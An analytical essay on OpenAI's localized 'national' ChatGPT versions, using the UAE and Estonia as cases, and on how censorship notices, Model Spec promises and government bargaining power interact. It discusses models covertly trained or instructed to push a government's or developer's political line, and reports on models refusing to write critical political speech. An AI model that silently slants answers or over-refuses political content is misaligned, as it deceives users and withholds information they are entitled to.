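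Few countries can build a leading AI model, and according to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), governments keep asking for one they can adapt. Under OpenAI's policy, a national version may use local languages and accents, respect local laws and reflect local norms. The language and tone may change, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented." If a law requires OpenAI to omit something, each affected response will state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the omitted content.

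The policy rests on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. In it, OpenAI (2025) sets red lines for every use of its models but limits several other promises to products it offers directly to consumers.

| Promise | ChatGPT for consumers | Versions run by organizations or developers |
|---|---|---|
| No persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or erosion of civic participation | Required | Required |
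| Privacy | Required | Required |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Required | Encouraged |
| Same substance and balance of facts | Required, with an exception for legal compliance | Encouraged |
| Notice of content removed or added | Required | Encouraged |

Developers have a lot of freedom as a result. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user who asks for the model's opinion gets a firm argument against the policy, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI prohibits some deliberate deception but generally allows this kind of customization.

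The promises about consumer versions leave a smaller gap. Localization cannot override binding rules, but the rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the Model Spec. OpenAI argues there that refusing to discuss a polarizing subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative," which is much like the objection that pluralism entrenches existing power. Binding rules on objectivity still restrict biased omissions in ChatGPT, so a national version for consumers could not drop every awkward subject.

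### The projects in the UAE and Estonia

Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported for the news site Semafor that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a ChatGPT fluent in the local Arabic dialect that might also restrict content. OpenAI officials told him it was for the government's use. One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. With only one source for this hope, and the parties still settling the details, the report does not establish that OpenAI agreed.

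Residents can still use the global ChatGPT. OpenAI plans to restrict only content that Emirati law prohibits, and to tell users when it does so. The consumer promises cover this service, but probably not a version that the government runs for itself.

OpenAI's method of making national versions could also limit how much disclosure tells users. Albergotti explains that the company gives an existing model further training because building a new one would be too expensive. If a filter deletes a paragraph, the company can tell the user what is missing, but a model trained to favor a government would write a different paragraph, leaving no deletion to report.

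On November 2, 2026, OpenAI and Abu Dhabi organizations signed four agreements. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, a state news agency report, describes one in which OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against government rules. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. The aim is an "AI-native" government, but the Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* notes that there is only one pilot so far, on food imports. Another agreement commits OpenAI and a G42 subsidiary to five years of joint work in government, business and education. The announcement does not mention a ChatGPT with a political line, so it is unclear whether that project has gone ahead.

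The UAE also has its own AI models. In 2023 a G42 subsidiary and Abu Dhabi's AI university released Jais, an Arabic and English model that anyone can download and modify. Techmgzn's *UAE Company G42 Will Soon Launch Three ChatGPT Platforms* quotes G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, saying that the industry's big companies did not serve Arabic "at all." His complaint had merit, and decolonial critics of AI would welcome a locally owned alternative. But G42's chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. Building the model at home made the UAE more independent of American companies but did not give ordinary residents more control.

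In Estonia, OpenAI is adapting ChatGPT Edu, its product for educational institutions, to local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI does not require the consumer promises there either, because ChatGPT Edu is an organizational product. An Estonian student's main protection against a political line is therefore Estonia's competitive elections, independent courts and free press. The voice claim can still apply in a democracy. More than a quarter of Estonia's people speak Russian as their first language, and the country is moving all its schools to teaching in Estonian. A tutor that follows the national curriculum could explain hard passages to Russian-speaking students in Russian, or it could use only Estonian. Many of these students' parents can vote on the school policy, and all of them can criticize it without risking prison.

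### How the policy would handle a question about gay rights

Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content. Suppose a student there asks the global ChatGPT whether gay couples should be able to marry. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT should answer most moral questions by describing the relevant laws, norms and points of view without taking a side. The student should therefore get the main arguments for and against, much as a student in Canada would.

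The law might treat arguments for gay marriage as promotion but is unlikely to prohibit arguments against it. If OpenAI removes only what the law prohibits, the student gets the case against and a notice that some information is missing for legal reasons. Every remaining sentence may be accurate, but the answer is now one-sided. OpenAI could restore the balance by removing the arguments against as well, but then it would be censoring more than the law requires. The student at least knows from the notice that the answer is incomplete, but still doesn't see the missing arguments.

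Suppose he asks instead whether the police could arrest him for dating a man. OpenAI promises easy access to safety-critical information, which should include the penalties he faces. Stating those penalties does not promote anything. It is less clear whether the promise covers help finding a sympathetic lawyer.

He might also ask whether it is wrong to imprison people for being gay. OpenAI wants its models to say clearly that "fundamental human rights violations" are wrong, and gives slavery and genocide as examples. In a 1994 case from Tasmania, the United Nations Human Rights Committee found that a law against sex between men violated the right to privacy. On that basis, a model could reasonably say that such imprisonment is wrong too. But if the country prohibits saying so, the exception for legal compliance lets OpenAI remove the statement.

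The wording of the notice also matters. OpenAI's policy describes a message about removed information, but in Albergotti's example, ChatGPT might tell the user that the *request* violates the law. A frightened student could take this as a warning that he has broken the law by asking.

If a civil servant asked a government-run version the same questions, OpenAI would not require any notice. The government might instruct the model to defend official policy on homosexuality. The red line against manipulation could rule this out, but OpenAI's example about affirmative action suggests that a one-sided answer alone does not cross it.

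### Who can set and change the terms

In the UAE project, both parties have bargaining power. OpenAI needs money and electricity, and the UAE wants better models than its own developers can build. In May 2025, under an agreement developed with the US government, companies from the two countries announced a one-gigawatt computing center in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in American infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares that October. By November 2026, funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a further $20 billion to $30 billion of financing (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). It is harder for OpenAI to refuse a government whose money it wants, and residents have nothing comparable to bargain with, though none of this proves that OpenAI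 traded away anyone's freedom of speech.

Many residents have a stake in the outcome. Gulf News' *ChatGPT creator OpenAI has announced a new feature for UAE business users* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 60% of people aged 18 to 24 in the UAE use ChatGPT every week. Roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners and cannot vote. Citizens can vote only if the rulers have put them on the voter list, and they elect only half of an advisory council. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI invites public feedback on the rules, but an internal group approves the final text. A gay Emirati can send OpenAI a comment more safely than he can petition his government, but OpenAI does not have to act on it.

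The freezing claim fits this case less well, because OpenAI has often revised the Model Spec since 2024 and a government can change its speech laws. But those who set the terms can also make them worse, for example by withdrawing the promise of disclosure. Residents who want better terms may have to oppose the law itself, and if they risk prison for doing so, the terms may still be fixed for them. In 2018 an Emirati court sentenced the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison, partly for social media posts that it found insulting to the state.

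As for the standards claim, the red lines give critics clear grounds to condemn some uses. If officials used a national ChatGPT to identify gay residents for arrest, OpenAI could not excuse it as local custom. The red line on civic participation is weaker in countries where citizens have almost no political power, which need it most, because a model's erosion of participation is harder to see there than in countries where citizens choose their government. Like the disagreement point in Nash's bargaining model, the standard takes the existing situation as its baseline. Judging that baseline unfair requires a further standard, such as a human right to take part in government.

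### Is a disclosed restriction better than nothing?

OpenAI's best defense is that withdrawing would hurt the people critics want to protect. The gay student may use ChatGPT to understand a medical diagnosis, apply for jobs abroad or look up the laws that affect him. Google made a similar argument in 2006, when it opened a censored search engine in China that told users when it had removed results. It closed the service in 2010, after hackers targeted the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The closure did not give Chinese users freer searches, since most relied on Baidu, a domestic rival that also censored results.

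This is a strong argument for offering a restricted consumer service over offering none. It does not justify a government version with an undisclosed political line, because OpenAI could supply the government with translation and permit checks without that line. It also does not justify restrictions beyond what the law requires.

Defenders can add that users have alternatives. OpenAI points out that anyone who uses an organization's version can also use the consumer one. Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, since people can run small open models on their own phones. Like the right of exit that Kukathas defends, these options help people who know about them and have time to use them. The alternatives may also restrict speech more than they appear to. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the body that reviews Meta's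 content decisions, examined how often models refuse to write critical flyers and poems in different jurisdictions. It warns that applications built on many major models may be spreading speech restrictions inadvertently, in which case users are unlikely to see a notice about the law when a model refuses.

Experience with internet censorship suggests that disclosure could help, but not reliably. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that when China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users got software to evade the block and then used it to reach other forbidden sites. The loss was obvious to these users, who wanted to keep using Instagram. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and found that access alone did not lead them to read politically sensitive news. Students who were also temporarily encouraged to read it kept reading it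 after the encouragement ended. A brief notice that information is missing may therefore do little unless it also helps people find it, and the law may forbid that help.

Notices could even discourage people from asking, because a student or civil servant who sees a legal warning may well wonder who else can see the question. OpenAI (2025) says it gives governments user data only under legal process consistent with international human rights norms, or in emergencies that threaten life or serious injury. That is a meaningful protection, but users cannot check how OpenAI applies it. UAE organizations can also choose to store their ChatGPT data inside the country. Emirati law generally requires consent for the use of personal data but makes exceptions, including for the public interest, according to The National (2025).

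Researchers could test this by randomly giving some users a specific notice and others an unexplained refusal, in a country where the study would not endanger anyone. They could then measure whether people understood what was missing, found it elsewhere, or stopped asking about the subject. OpenAI could also publish the number of removals by country, topic and law, and let outsiders compare each national version's answers with the global version's. Researchers would need to report results separately for the people most affected, because an average over all users would mostly reflect people who never see a notice. Interviewers would have to reach gay residents and government critics through organizations those people trust, and strongly protect their identities. A fall in removals would be hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean either that the law had loosened or that people had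 learned not to ask.
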